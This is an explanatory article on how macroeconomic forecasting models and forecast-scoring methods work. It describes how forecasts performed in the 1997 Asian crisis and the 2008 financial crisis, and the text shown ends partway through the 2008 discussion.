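# How macroeconomic forecasting models perform in financial crises and the COVID-19 recession, and why their forecast intervals widen at turning points

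## What do these models predict, and how is their accuracy measured?

Macroeconomic forecasting models predict quantities that describe a whole economy, such as gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what the economy produces), unemployment and inflation. Central banks set interest rates partly on the basis of such forecasts, and finance ministries use them to plan budgets. Most forecasts are of growth rates, and each has a horizon, the time between the last available data and the date predicted. *LGB+* (2026), which compares current methods on US data, has a typical design. It covers six variables at horizons of one, two and four quarters, with a separate model for each horizon. For five of the variables, it also compares the models with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's poll of economists.

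### The model families

An autoregression (AR) predicts a variable from its own past. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, writes it as

$$Y_t = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i Y_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $Y_t$ might be GDP growth in quarter $t$, $\mu$ is a constant, $\phi_i$ is the weight on growth $i$ quarters earlier, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the shock, the part of growth that its past does not predict. Suppose there is one lag, with $\mu = 1$ and $\phi = 0.5$. Growth of 4% last quarter then gives forecasts of 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the next three quarters, on the way to a long-run average of 2%. After a quarter of −6% the forecasts run −2%, 0% and 1%. So the model can predict a recovery once a recession has begun, but from growth of 2% it predicts 2% for ever. Autoregressions are nonetheless hard to beat in ordinary times, and most studies use one as the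 benchmark.

A vector autoregression (VAR) gives every variable a weight on the past of every other. In the notation of Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, with the lags written out,

$$y_t = \Pi_0 + \Pi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \Pi_p y_{t-p} + v_t, \qquad v_t \sim N(0, \Sigma_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is a list of variables, each $\Pi_i$ is a table of weights, $v_t$ is a list of shocks, and $\Sigma_t$ contains the shocks' variances and covariances. Unlike an autoregression, a VAR can use changes in other variables that preceded past downturns, such as a jump in borrowing costs, to predict a downturn while growth is still normal. In the simplest version, $\Sigma_t$ is constant. With stochastic volatility, it changes over time, so forecasts are more uncertain in some periods than in others.

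VARs are hard to estimate because they have many coefficients. Carriero and colleagues use 16 monthly variables. With twelve lags of each, a VAR of this size has 193 coefficients in every equation, and forty years of monthly data provide only 480 observations to estimate them. To address this, a Bayesian VAR combines the data with a prior belief about the coefficients, commonly that each variable depends mainly on its own recent past. Carriero and colleagues show that in a model with a single coefficient, the resulting estimate is a weighted average, $(1-\kappa)$ times the prior value plus $\kappa$ times the value that fits the data best. The more informative the data are, the closer $\kappa$ is to 1. If the prior value is 0, the best-fitting value is 0.8 and $\kappa = 0.25$, the estimate is 0.2.

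Many economic indicators rise and fall together, so dynamic factor models use a few common factors in place of most of them. In *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021) extract at most eight factors from 112 monthly UK series, from retail sales to share prices. One of their models is an autoregression with these factors added as predictors.

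Structural models start from economic theory. The standard kind is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Its equations describe households choosing how much to work and spend, firms setting prices, a central bank following an interest-rate rule, and random shocks that disturb all of them. Once solved and simplified to linear form, the model behaves much like a VAR with tight restrictions on the coefficients. A forecaster can trace its predictions to named causes, but the forecasts leave out any mechanism the theory omits, such as a run on banks.

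Machine learning includes several methods that economists borrowed from computer science or share with it. Penalised regression is the closest of these to older econometric practice. It chooses coefficients that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, and the elastic net uses a mixture of the two. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traces the connection to econometrics, citing a 2008 study by De Mol and co-authors. That study showed that ridge regression approaches a dynamic factor model when the predictors are strongly correlated, as macroeconomic series usually are. It also found that the lasso predicts about as well, but that its choice of predictors is unstable.

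A regression tree sorts past periods into groups by a series of splits, such as whether unemployment was rising or whether share prices had fallen by more than some threshold. It then predicts the average outcome of the present period's group. A random forest averages many such trees, 500 in the study by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, each fitted to a different random part of the data. Boosted trees are fitted one after another, each to the errors left by the earlier ones. Every forecast from a plain random forest is an average of past outcomes, so it cannot fall outside their range. If the worst quarter in the data is −2%, the forest will never predict −5%. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues say the same limit applies to boosted trees.

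Neural networks pass the predictors through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The network in the UK study has two such layers, of 32 and 16 units, and the final prediction is the average of the predictions from five separately fitted networks. Its predictions can fall outside the range of past outcomes, but they are not guaranteed to be accurate there.

### Point forecasts, densities and their scores

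Any of these models can produce a point forecast, for example growth of 2% next quarter. A density forecast gives a probability for every possible outcome. If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, the 90% forecast interval runs from about 0.4% to 3.6%, and the 5% quantile is about 0.4%. A VAR produces a density forecast by assuming a distribution for the shocks. Chi and colleagues estimate the quantiles directly, without assuming a shape for the distribution. They write that earlier work dealt mostly with point forecasts and that interest in the whole distribution has grown over the past decade, much of it under the name of growth-at-risk.

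The usual measure of accuracy for point forecasts is the root mean squared error (RMSE). If a model's errors over four quarters are 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −5 percentage points, their squares are 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 25. The mean of the squares is 6.6, and the RMSE is its square root, 2.6 points. The last quarter accounts for 94% of the sum of the squares. An RMSE means little by itself, because some variables and some decades are harder to predict than others, so researchers divide it by the RMSE of a benchmark over the same quarters. If the benchmark is an autoregression with errors of 1, −1, 1 and −6 points, its RMSE is 3.1 and the ratio is 0.82, which means the model's RMSE is 18% lower. A ratio over a long sample can hide changes in how models rank. In *LGB+*, most models that did well before COVID struggled afterwards, and vice versa.

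Coverage is the simplest check on forecast intervals. If 30 of 40 outcomes fall inside a model's 90% intervals, coverage is 75%, and the intervals were too narrow or in the wrong place. Chance alone could produce some shortfall, so economists commonly test for this with Peter Christoffersen's likelihood-ratio statistic. For 10 misses in 40 where the model implies 4, the statistic is 7.4. If the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 6.6 only one time in a hundred. Christoffersen's procedure also tests whether the misses are independent of one another, because intervals that hold for nine years and then fail for a whole year still have 90% coverage.

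*Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025) reports coverage and independence tests for 68% forecast intervals eight quarters ahead. For real GDP, a VAR with drifting coefficients and stochastic volatility has a coverage statistic of 26.0 and an independence statistic of 0.02, so the share of outcomes inside the intervals is far from 68%, but the misses show no sign of clustering. The coverage statistic is large whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. For the credit spread, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, a variant of the same model has a coverage statistic of 1.7 and an independence statistic of 23.9, so its intervals contain about the right share of outcomes, but the misses cluster. Even a correct model would produce some clustering at this horizon, because two successive eight-quarter forecasts share seven quarters of shocks.

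The log score reflects both how wide a forecast's interval is and how far outside it the outcome fell, which coverage does not. It is the logarithm of the density that the forecast assigned to the outcome, and higher is better. For example, suppose two normal density forecasts have a mean of 2%, one with a standard deviation of 1 point and the other of 3. If growth is 1%, the narrow forecast scores −1.4 and the wide one −2.1. If growth is −4%, the narrow forecast scores −18.9 and the wide one −4.0. After one quarter of −4% growth, it would take about 23 quarters of 1% growth for the narrow forecast's total score to catch up with the wide one's. Bayesian model comparisons, such as Carriero and colleagues' for the pandemic, are based on sums of these scores.

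The quantile score, also known as the pinball loss, judges one part of the distribution at a time. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile $\tau$ and an outcome $y$, Chi and colleagues define it as

$$L_\tau(y,q) = \tau \max(y-q,0) + (1-\tau)\max(q-y,0)$$

and here lower is better. Let the forecast of the 5% quantile of growth be −1%. Growth of 2% costs 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. Growth of −5% costs 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. Each point by which the outcome falls below the forecast costs 19 times as much as a point above it, and with those weights the average loss is smallest when outcomes fall below $q$ exactly one time in twenty. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by shading the number up or down. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the idea to all quantiles at once and so judges the full density.

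### Testing on data the forecaster could have had

A forecast score is informative only if the model was not fitted to the data it is scored on. With enough coefficients, almost any model will fit the past closely, including its recessions. In an out-of-sample test, the researcher fits the model to data up to some date, forecasts the next period, moves the date forward and repeats. *LGB+* refits its models every eight quarters on a window of data that grows over time. Chi and colleagues describe a further step used in machine learning, in which the researcher holds back part of the earlier data and uses it to choose the strength of the penalty or the number of layers, so that the final test period does not influence the model's design.

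Researchers call most such exercises "pseudo" out-of-sample because someone running one in 2021 knows that 2008 happened and may pick variables accordingly. Statistical agencies also revise their figures for years, so a test that uses today's figures gives the model information that nobody had at the time. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their exercise does not account for these revisions.

Croushore, an economist who helped build the standard archive of old US figures, uses the word "vintage" for the data as they stood on a given date. His examples suggest that data revisions are a substantial problem. Annualized US growth in the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% in the first vintage, as high as 9.6% in vintages from 1981 and 1982, and 4.9% in those from the early 2000s. The US index of leading indicators, which the Commerce Department designed to give early warning of recessions, was still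 rising in the September 1974 vintage, ten months after a recession had begun. The department then changed how it built the index, and the December 1989 vintage predicts the same recession well.

Data revisions alter a forecast by changing the latest figures fed into the model, the coefficients, and sometimes the number of lags a selection rule picks. Croushore and Tom Stark repeatedly forecast growth for the last quarter of 1975 with the same kind of autoregression and the same span of years, varying only the data vintage. The forecasts ranged from 4.9% to 10.7%. Over the full sample, revised data improved forecasts of inflation but did not significantly improve forecasts of output growth. Still, when a new model tested on revised data beats forecasts published at the time, the cause may be the better data and not the model.

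Researchers must also decide which vintage of the data counts as the outcome. In January 2009 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2009), the agency that compiles US GDP, estimated that output fell at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later it revised the figure to 6.2%. A forecast of −4% would be off by 0.2 percentage points against the January figure and by 2.2 points against the February one. Nowcasts made during a crisis are especially sensitive to such revisions, because they are built from early figures and often judged against them.

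### The three downturns

The Asian crisis began on 2 July 1997, when Thailand let its currency fall against the dollar. *Asian Financial Crisis*, by Carson and Clark, describes how banks and companies across the region had borrowed heavily abroad, often for short terms, while fixed exchange rates masked the risk. Foreign lenders then pulled back from one country after another. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects and the Developing Countries 1998/1999*, the swing from capital inflows to outflows between 1996 and 1997 was more than $100 billion for Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, or 11% of their pre-crisis GDP. In the worst quarter, Indonesia's output was 18.3% lower than a year earlier.

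The financial crisis began with a collapse of credit in rich countries. US housing activity peaked in 2006, and by 2007 losses on mortgage-related assets were straining financial markets worldwide (Weinberg, *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*). The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates US recessions, places this one between December 2007 and June 2009. According to Rich's *The Great Recession*, US GDP fell 4.3% from peak to trough, and unemployment rose from 5% to 9.5% by the recession's end. World GDP per head fell by nearly 3% in 2009, according to the World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026).

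The pandemic recession came from outside the economy. COVID-19 and the lockdowns stopped much of production and spending within weeks, and the US recession lasted only from February to April 2020. Carriero and colleagues note that US payroll employment fell by about 15% in April alone, nearly 16 times the previous monthly record. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020) estimated that GDP fell at an annual rate of 32.9%, or about 9.5% within the quarter. Over all of 2020, world output fell 2.7% according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2025), and output in advanced economies fell 3.9% according to the *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

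*Another “Unprecedented” Crisis?* (Ong and Choo, 2020) compares the episodes. The table gives each economy's year-on-year GDP growth, in percent, in its worst quarter. A positive number means that output never fell year on year. The 2020 figures are those available in September 2020.

| Economy | Asian crisis | Financial crisis | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | −18.3 | +4.1 | −5.3 |
| Thailand | −12.5 | −4.3 | −12.2 |
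| Malaysia | −11.2 | −5.8 | −17.1 |
| South Korea | −7.2 | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| Japan | −1.5 | −8.6 | −9.9 |
| Euro area | +1.8 | −5.6 | −15.0 |
| United Kingdom | +2.6 | −5.8 | −21.7 |
| United States | +4.1 | −3.9 | −9.1 |

Three episodes are very few for a statistical test. If a model is no better than its benchmark and each crisis is a coin toss between them, the model still has a one in eight chance of winning all three. Among sixteen such models, two would do so on average. Including earlier recessions helps only a little. The World Bank counts five global recessions since 1960, and the NBER lists twelve US contractions since 1948, several of which predate much of the financial data that current models use.

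Counting quarters instead of crises does not solve the problem. The US recession of 2007–09 lasted six quarters. Even if a model's 90% forecast intervals were correct and its misses independent, there would be an 11% chance of two or more of the six outcomes falling outside them, so 67% coverage in that recession would prove little. The misses are also not independent, because one collapse of credit drove all six quarters. Adding more countries does not solve this, because the same shock can hit many of them at once. GDP per head fell in close to 90% of economies in 2020, all hit by the same virus. Crises are also hard to pool because they differ. A variable that tracks short-term foreign debt might have been useful in Thailand's 1997 crisis, but it had no bearing on a lockdown.

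## How wrong were forecasts of the Asian crisis of 1997-98?

In the spring of 1997 forecasters expected East Asia's boom to continue. In May the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 7.0% for Thailand and 6.3% for South Korea in 1998. A month earlier the Asian Development Bank (ADB) had forecast 7.9% for Indonesia, according to *Prediction Errors of Macroeconomic Indicators and Economic Shocks for ASEAN Member States* (Ambashi, 2022). Indonesia's growth had averaged 8% a year from 1989 to 1996, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, so an autoregression would probably have produced a similar forecast.

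The IMF agreed emergency loans to Thailand in August 1997, Indonesia in November and Korea in December. Each loan came with economic forecasts and a programme of policies that the government promised to follow. IMF staff reviewed the programmes every few months and revised the forecasts. The table shows successive forecasts of growth in 1998, in percent. Most of the figures come from *IMF-Supported Programs in Indonesia, Korea, and Thailand*, a staff review by Lane, Ghosh and colleagues (1999), and from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Recent Capital Account Crises* (2003). The others are from the IMF's *Press Conference of Michael Mussa, Economic Counsellor and Director, Research Department* (1997), the Los Angeles Times (1998) and *Revisions of Growth Outlook of Selected East Asian Economies*, by Japan's Cabinet Office.

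| Date of forecast | Thailand | Indonesia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 1997 | +7.0 | +7.9 | +6.3 |
| First IMF programme, August–December 1997 | +3 to +4 | +3 | +2.5 |
| December 1997 to February 1998 | 0, then −3 to −3.5 | 0 | just above 0 |
| April 1998 | −3.1 | −5 | −0.8 |
| May–June 1998 | −4 to −5 | below −10 | −2 |
| July 1998 | | −10 to −15 | −4 |
| August–September 1998 | −6 to −8 | | −5 |
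| October 1998 | −8 | −15 | −7 |
| Outcome | −10.8 | −13.1 | −6.7 |

Several of Indonesia's figures are for the fiscal year from April 1998 to March 1999, when output fell by 13.6%. For Korea in December 1997, Japan's Cabinet Office lists "more than 3%", but both IMF sources list 2.5%.

The first programme forecasts were too high by about 14 percentage points for Thailand, 16 for Indonesia and 9 for Korea. In April 1998, a quarter of the way through the year, the errors were still between 6 and 8 points. The largest single cut for the region came in October 1998, when the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* put growth in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand together at −10.4%, 7.7 points lower than in May.

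By October some forecasts had become too pessimistic. Indonesia's output fell by two points less than the IMF then expected, and world output grew by 2.8%, not 2.0%. Thailand's output fell by 10.8%, 2.8 points more than the October forecast, but the size of that error is uncertain. The ADB was publishing the 10.8% figure about three years later, so the gap reflects both a misjudgment of the final months and later revisions to the data. The revisions matter little when assessing the first programme's forecast for Thailand, which was wrong by more than 11 points whether output fell by 8.0% or 10.8%.

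### Why the forecasts fell in steps

Lane and colleagues explain that the IMF's programme forecasts were conditional on the programme succeeding and investors' confidence returning. Suppose that in December 1997 there was a 60% chance that foreign banks would keep lending to Korea, with growth of 2.5%, and a 40% chance that they would pull out, with growth of −7%. The mean is −1.3%, but the programme forecast is 2.5%. Because the forecast already assumes good news, such news changes it little, while bad news leads to repeated cuts. Korea's forecast fell seven times in the table and never rose. If a forecast uses all the available information, its next revision should be roughly as likely to go up as down, so the probability of seven falls in a row would be about 1 in 128.

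The figures were also negotiated. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF expected growth in Korea to be below 2.5%, but the Korean government was reluctant to accept a lower number. On 19 December, two weeks after the IMF approved the loan, the IMF's chief economist, Michael Mussa, told reporters that in his personal view the forecast was "decidedly on the optimistic side". Lane and colleagues add that the IMF and the governments seem to have leaned towards optimism partly because they feared that a realistic forecast would worsen the panic. They judge that the large revisions that followed damaged the programmes' credibility anyway.

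Lane and colleagues compare the IMF's figures with *Consensus Forecasts*, a monthly survey of about a dozen private institutions, which had no government to negotiate with and no programme to defend. The private forecasters recognised the severity of the downturn somewhat earlier, but the differences were not systematically large, and they too lowered their forecasts repeatedly. In July 1998, J.P. Morgan's *Asian Financial Markets* (1998) was still reporting another round of sharp cuts to forecasts. Negotiation and tact can therefore explain only a small part of the IMF's error, unless private forecasters were simply following the IMF.

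Most of it came from the flight of capital, which neither group foresaw. In December 1997 the IMF expected a net inflow of $3.3 billion into Korea in 1998, not counting official loans. It changed this to an outflow of $3.8 billion in February, $11.0 billion in May, $14.9 billion in July and $16.0 billion in November. Capital leaving a country pushes down its currency, and many Asian companies had debts in dollars. Indonesia's first programme assumed an average exchange rate of 3,210 rupiah to the dollar for the coming fiscal year, but in June 1998 the rate reached 16,650. At that rate, a company needed more than five times as many rupiah to repay a dollar debt as it would have at the assumed rate. Companies in this position cut their investment, and banks with mounting bad loans were too weak to lend. The IMF had forecast that Indonesia's fixed investment would fall by 0.4%, but it fell by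 33%.

These losses gave lenders another reason to leave, which weakened the currency further. Lane and colleagues say that forecasters could account for the outflows only as the crisis unfolded, partly because they came from self-fulfilling expectations. If each bank withdraws its money when it expects the others to do so, the same economy can end up in either of two very different states, and forecasters cannot tell which from data on exports or budgets.

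Still, the Independent Evaluation Office considers some of the errors avoidable. It faults the IMF for lacking a framework to analyze how a falling currency affects the balance sheets of companies and banks. Few macroeconomists studied balance sheets at the time, it says, although the idea that a devaluation could shrink an economy with foreign-currency debts dated back at least to Carlos Diaz-Alejandro's work in 1963. Some of the necessary data were also missing. Part of Korea's reported foreign reserves consisted of claims on overseas branches of Korean banks, which the central bank could not quickly turn into cash. Jack Boorman, who directed the IMF department behind the staff review, named poor information on reserves as one reason for the optimism about growth, as Agence France-Presse reported in *IMF Says It Misread Severity of Asian Crisis* (1999).

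Past crises were a mixed guide to how far growth would fall in Asia. In Mexico growth went from 4% in 1994 to −6% in 1995 after a currency collapse, and Lane and colleagues think this might have led forecasters to expect something worse in Asia. But they also found that in IMF member countries whose currencies fell by 25% or more between 1975 and 1996, growth typically slowed by only 0.6 percentage points, or by a little over 4 points where it had been above 5% before the crisis. Subtracting 4 points from growth of 7% or 8% gives 3% or 4%, close to the first programme forecasts, so on this evidence those forecasts were reasonable for an ordinary currency crisis.

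The IMF erred in the other direction a year later, when it was too pessimistic about Brazil. Brazil's currency collapsed in January 1999, and the IMF, partly in reaction to its mistakes in Asia, made a deliberately cautious forecast that output would fall by 3.8% that year. Output grew by 0.8%. The Brazilian government had protected companies against a fall in the currency, at great cost to itself. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, IMF staff had correctly recognised that the banks were fairly strong and that companies had little exposure to foreign currency, but they kept the forecast low, partly to persuade markets that Brazil could carry its debt even if output did badly.

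### Models that tried to predict the crisis itself

Growth forecasts would have been much better if forecasters had known which currencies were about to collapse. Economists had built models to predict such collapses, mostly after Mexico's crisis. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) tested how useful three models proposed before 1997 would have been in late 1996.

The first is the "signals" method of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart. For each country and month, they average the percentage falls in the currency and in foreign reserves, weighted to make the two equally variable. A month counts as a crisis if this average is more than three standard deviations above its mean. They follow 15 monthly indicators, such as exports, share prices and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for price differences between countries).

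An indicator gives a signal when it passes a threshold, which is a percentile of the country's own history. With a threshold of 80 for credit growth, for example, there is a signal whenever credit growth is among the highest 20% of that country's observations. The percentile is the same everywhere, but the growth rate it corresponds to varies from country to country. To choose the percentile, the researchers sort all past months into four groups:

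| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

They then choose the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio,

$$\frac{B/(B+D)}{A/(A+C)}$$

which is the share of calm months with a false signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a correct one. Suppose there are 100 pre-crisis months and 400 calm ones, and the indicator signals in 30 of the first and 40 of the second. The ratio is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. A crisis follows 43% of the signals, compared with 20% of all months. An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of about 1.

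Berg and Pattillo recalculated the noise-to-signal ratios for 23 countries with data from 1970 to April 1995. They had to stop there because the 24-month window for judging later signals was still open in April 1997. The best indicator was the real exchange rate's deviation from its trend, with a ratio of 0.25, followed by the growth of broad money relative to reserves (0.39) and the change in reserves (0.44). Eight of the 15 indicators were informative. Falling share prices (1.59) and bank deposits (1.63) were worse than random.

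In the last step, Kaminsky combines the indicators by adding up the signals present in a given month, each weighted by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. A real exchange rate signal counts for 4.0, and a domestic credit signal, which has a ratio of 0.78, counts for 1.3. The crisis probability for a given total is the share of past months with that total that were followed by a crisis within 24 months.

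Frankel and Rose used a probit model instead. It estimates the effects of all the variables together:

$$P(\text{crash}) = \Phi(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k)$$

Here the $x$'s are the variables, the $\beta$'s are their weights, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The probit uses the size of each variable, whereas the signals method treats an indicator just past its threshold the same as one far beyond it. Frankel and Rose had annual data on more than 100 developing countries, which let them include the make-up of each country's foreign debt. In Berg and Pattillo's version, fitted to data up to 1996, each extra percentage point of exchange-rate overvaluation raises the probability of a crash by 0.17 points.

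Sachs, Tornell and Velasco tried to predict which countries a crisis would hit hardest, not when it would come. They studied 20 countries in the months after Mexico's devaluation of December 1994. In their regression, an overvalued currency and a lending boom made the damage worse only in countries with low reserves and weak fundamentals. The model explained 69% of the variation among the countries, but a close fit was easy to obtain with seven coefficients and 20 observations.

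Berg and Pattillo used each model to rank countries by predicted risk for 1997 and compared the ranking with how badly the countries were hit. The table's last column gives the probability of a correlation at least this far from zero if the model had no predictive power.

| Model | Rank correlation | Variance explained | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals method | 0.54 | 28% | 0.7% |
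| Probit | 0.33 | 11% | 25% |
| Cross-country regression | 0.11 | 1% | 61% |

Only the signals method passes the test, and its country rankings make that success less impressive. Its average probabilities for 1996 put the Philippines first and Brazil second among the 23 countries. Thailand, where the crisis began and hit hardest, came 16th, and Indonesia came 18th. Of the three countries that borrowed from the IMF, the method clearly succeeded only with Korea, which it ranked fourth. Much of the correlation comes from the bottom of the list, where the method correctly assigned low risks to countries such as Israel and Uruguay.

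The method did no better on timing. Of the 460 monthly observations between May 1995 and December 1997, 122 fell within the 24 months before a crisis. If an alarm means a predicted probability above 25%, the model raised 83 alarms, of which 52 were false, and it identified 31 of the 122 pre-crisis months. Crises followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the other months, a difference that Berg and Pattillo find statistically significant. Their test probably overstates the evidence, because one crisis can account for as many as 24 of the pre-crisis months. The model classified 69% of all months correctly, less than the 73% that someone who never predicted a crisis would have got right.

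The other two models failed for different reasons. Frankel and Rose's definition of a crash requires the currency to fall by at least 25% in annual data. The Asian currencies fell so late in 1997 that none of the countries met the definition that year. Comparable data were also available for only 13 of the 23 countries in the ranking. The regression by Sachs and co-authors was based on a single episode, whereas the signals method drew on about 70 past crises. When Berg and Pattillo refitted the regression with revised data for the same 20 countries, the exchange-rate effect was no longer statistically significant.

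Tornell later made small changes to the regression, fitted it to 1994–95 and "predicted" 1997 about as well as the signals method did. But he designed this version after the Asian crisis, so his test was only pseudo out-of-sample. The same is true of Berg and Pattillo's improved signals model, which explains 36% of the variance. None of the three models included short-term foreign debt relative to reserves, the variable that many economists emphasised afterwards. The IMF later developed its own early-warning systems, but according to the Independent Evaluation Office, none was robust enough for routine use as of 2003.

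### The same countries in three downturns

Ambashi sets the ADB's growth forecasts against outcomes for six members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so 1998 can be compared with the later crises. The ADB publishes forecasts each April for the current year and the next. The study uses the next-year forecasts, so those for 1998, 2009 and 2020 date from April 1997, April 2008 and April 2019. The series has a gap because the ADB found point forecasts so difficult in 1999 that it published no table of them. The errors below are outcomes minus forecasts, in percentage points.

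| Country | 1998 | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | −21.0 | −1.6 | −7.4 |
| Thailand | −17.4 | −7.5 | −9.9 |
| Malaysia | −15.9 | −7.5 | −10.3 |
| Singapore | −7.9 | −6.8 | −6.7 |
| Philippines | −7.1 | −5.1 | −16.0 |
| Viet Nam | −4.9 | −2.8 | −3.8 |
| Average | −12.4 | −5.2 | −9.0 |

The Asian crisis was a larger surprise than the pandemic for most of these countries. The forecasts did not signal a downturn in any of the three episodes. Growth forecasts for 2009, for example, ranged from 5.2% to 8.1%, so the size of each error depended almost entirely on how far growth fell.

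Forecasters missed different things in each crisis. Ambashi relates forecast errors between 2001 and 2021 to world growth, export growth and an index of uncertainty. These factors account for all of Thailand's error in 2009 and about 8 of the 10 percentage points in 2020. The explanation is after the fact because it uses world growth in the same year, but it suggests that a forecaster who had foreseen the global slump would have got Thailand roughly right. Foreseeing world growth would not have helped much in 1998, because the world economy still grew by 2.8%.

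The average error over all 32 years is negative for all six countries, but this does not necessarily reflect habitual optimism, since the forecasts for Malaysia, Singapore and Viet Nam were too high in fewer than half of the years. Thailand's average error of −1.69 points adds up to 54 points over the whole period, and 45 of them come from 1997, 1998, 2009 and 2020. Subtracting a constant from every forecast to remove the bias would make the forecasts worse in most ordinary years and barely improve them in a crisis.

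The errors were also closely correlated across countries. In the 1990s, Indonesia's forecast errors had a correlation of 0.99 with Malaysia's and 0.90 with Thailand's, mainly because a single shock made all three countries' errors very large in 1998.

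## How wrong were forecasts of the financial crisis of 2008-2010?

The US recession began in December 2007, but output declined slowly until the autumn of 2008. It fell steeply after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Forecasters failed to predict the start of the recession, then underestimated its depth, and later expected too quick a recovery.

### Missing the start

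In October 2007, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. It shrank by 3.3%, according to the 2011 estimate cited in *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011). The error of 5.9 percentage points was a little smaller than the Asian Development Bank's errors for Singapore and Thailand in 2009. Private forecasters also missed the recession. The Blue Chip consensus, which averages the forecasts of about 50 business economists, was for growth of at least 0.5% a quarter, or 2% a year.

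Official forecasters were slow to recognise the recession after it had begun. In June 2008, Federal Reserve Board staff still expected growth of 1% in 2008, 2.5% in 2009 and 3% in 2010, according to Sahm's *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession* (2015). On 16 September, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told its interest-rate committee that labour-market figures left no real doubt about a recession, but he expected only "quite slow growth", according to the transcript quoted in BloombergQuint's *Why So Many Economic Forecasters Missed the Great Recession*.

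Potter gives three reasons for the failure. New York Fed staff had found no convincing evidence that houses were overvalued, they had not analysed the rapid growth of new kinds of mortgage finance, and they gave too little weight to how financial losses and falling output reinforce each other. Forecasters had trouble with turning points well before this crisis. *How do the OECD Growth Projections for the G7 Economies Perform?*, an earlier review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of its own forecasts, found that they anticipated turning points poorly a year ahead and tended to be too high during slowdowns.

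Predicting the start of the downturn correctly would have removed only a small part of the forecast error, because the first months were mild. One structural model, discussed below, captured the initial slowdown by predicting growth barely above zero for early 2008, but it still missed the collapse at the end of the year.

### Underestimating the depth

In April 2008 the New York Fed staff's forecast of the unemployment rate at the end of 2009 was too low by 4.4 percentage points, or more than 6 million unemployed people. Judging by past errors, such a forecast would be within 0.7 points of the outcome 70% of the time. Potter calculates that this error would be about six standard deviations from zero if forecast errors followed a normal distribution. He considers unemployment the best test of a forecast of real activity because statisticians barely revise the figures.

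The staff also estimated the probability of outcomes much worse than their point forecast. Output fell by about 5% in the worst four quarters of the recession. Until the autumn of 2008, the staff put the probability of a recession that deep below 15%. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the bank, then pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as share prices had in other countries' depressions. When the staff took this into account, their estimate rose to about one half.

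Poor data explain part of the error in the GDP forecasts. In December 2008 the Board's staff expected output to fall by 0.5% over 2008. Sahm puts the actual fall at 2.75%. The staff based much of their forecast on spending data that the government had already published. A year later the official estimate for 2008 was a fall of 2%, still 0.75 points too small. The staff did better on the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy could sustain. Their December 2008 forecasts of the gap at the end of 2009 and 2010 were close to later estimates. Sahm attributes their greater pessimism about the gap to the sharp rise in unemployment, which was visible when the spending data still looked less weak.

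Nowcasting models were also inaccurate. The OECD's *Forecasting GDP during and after the Great Recession* (2016) compares two types of short-term model and finds that both made large errors during the recession, even in forecasts made around the date the GDP figure was published.

Wieland and Wolters (2010), in *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy*, tested whether six formal models could have forecast the five most recent US recessions at the time better than professionals did. Five were structural models of different sizes and ages, and the sixth was a Bayesian VAR. They refitted each model every quarter to the data available at that point. They also gave the models the average nowcast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, because professionals can follow monthly news that quarterly models cannot use.

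A later VoxEU column, *Macroeconomic model comparisons and forecast competitions*, shows that in the third quarter of 2008, before Lehman's collapse, the average professional forecaster expected growth to slow in the fourth quarter and then rebound. The models predicted higher growth than most professionals. In the fourth quarter the professionals cut their nowcast sharply, though not enough, and the models responded by predicting positive growth in the next quarter. Neither group came close to predicting a fall at an annual rate of as much as 6%. The older structural model and the Bayesian VAR also missed the collapse, so the failure was not specific to modern structural models.

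Pain, Lewis and colleagues (2014), in *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis*, find that the OECD's growth forecasts for the crisis years were further off for countries that were more open to trade or had more foreign banks. One likely reason is that forecasters underestimated how the crisis would spread across borders. The OECD has since tried to model this spread better. The paper also reports errors of similar size during the first oil shock of the 1970s.

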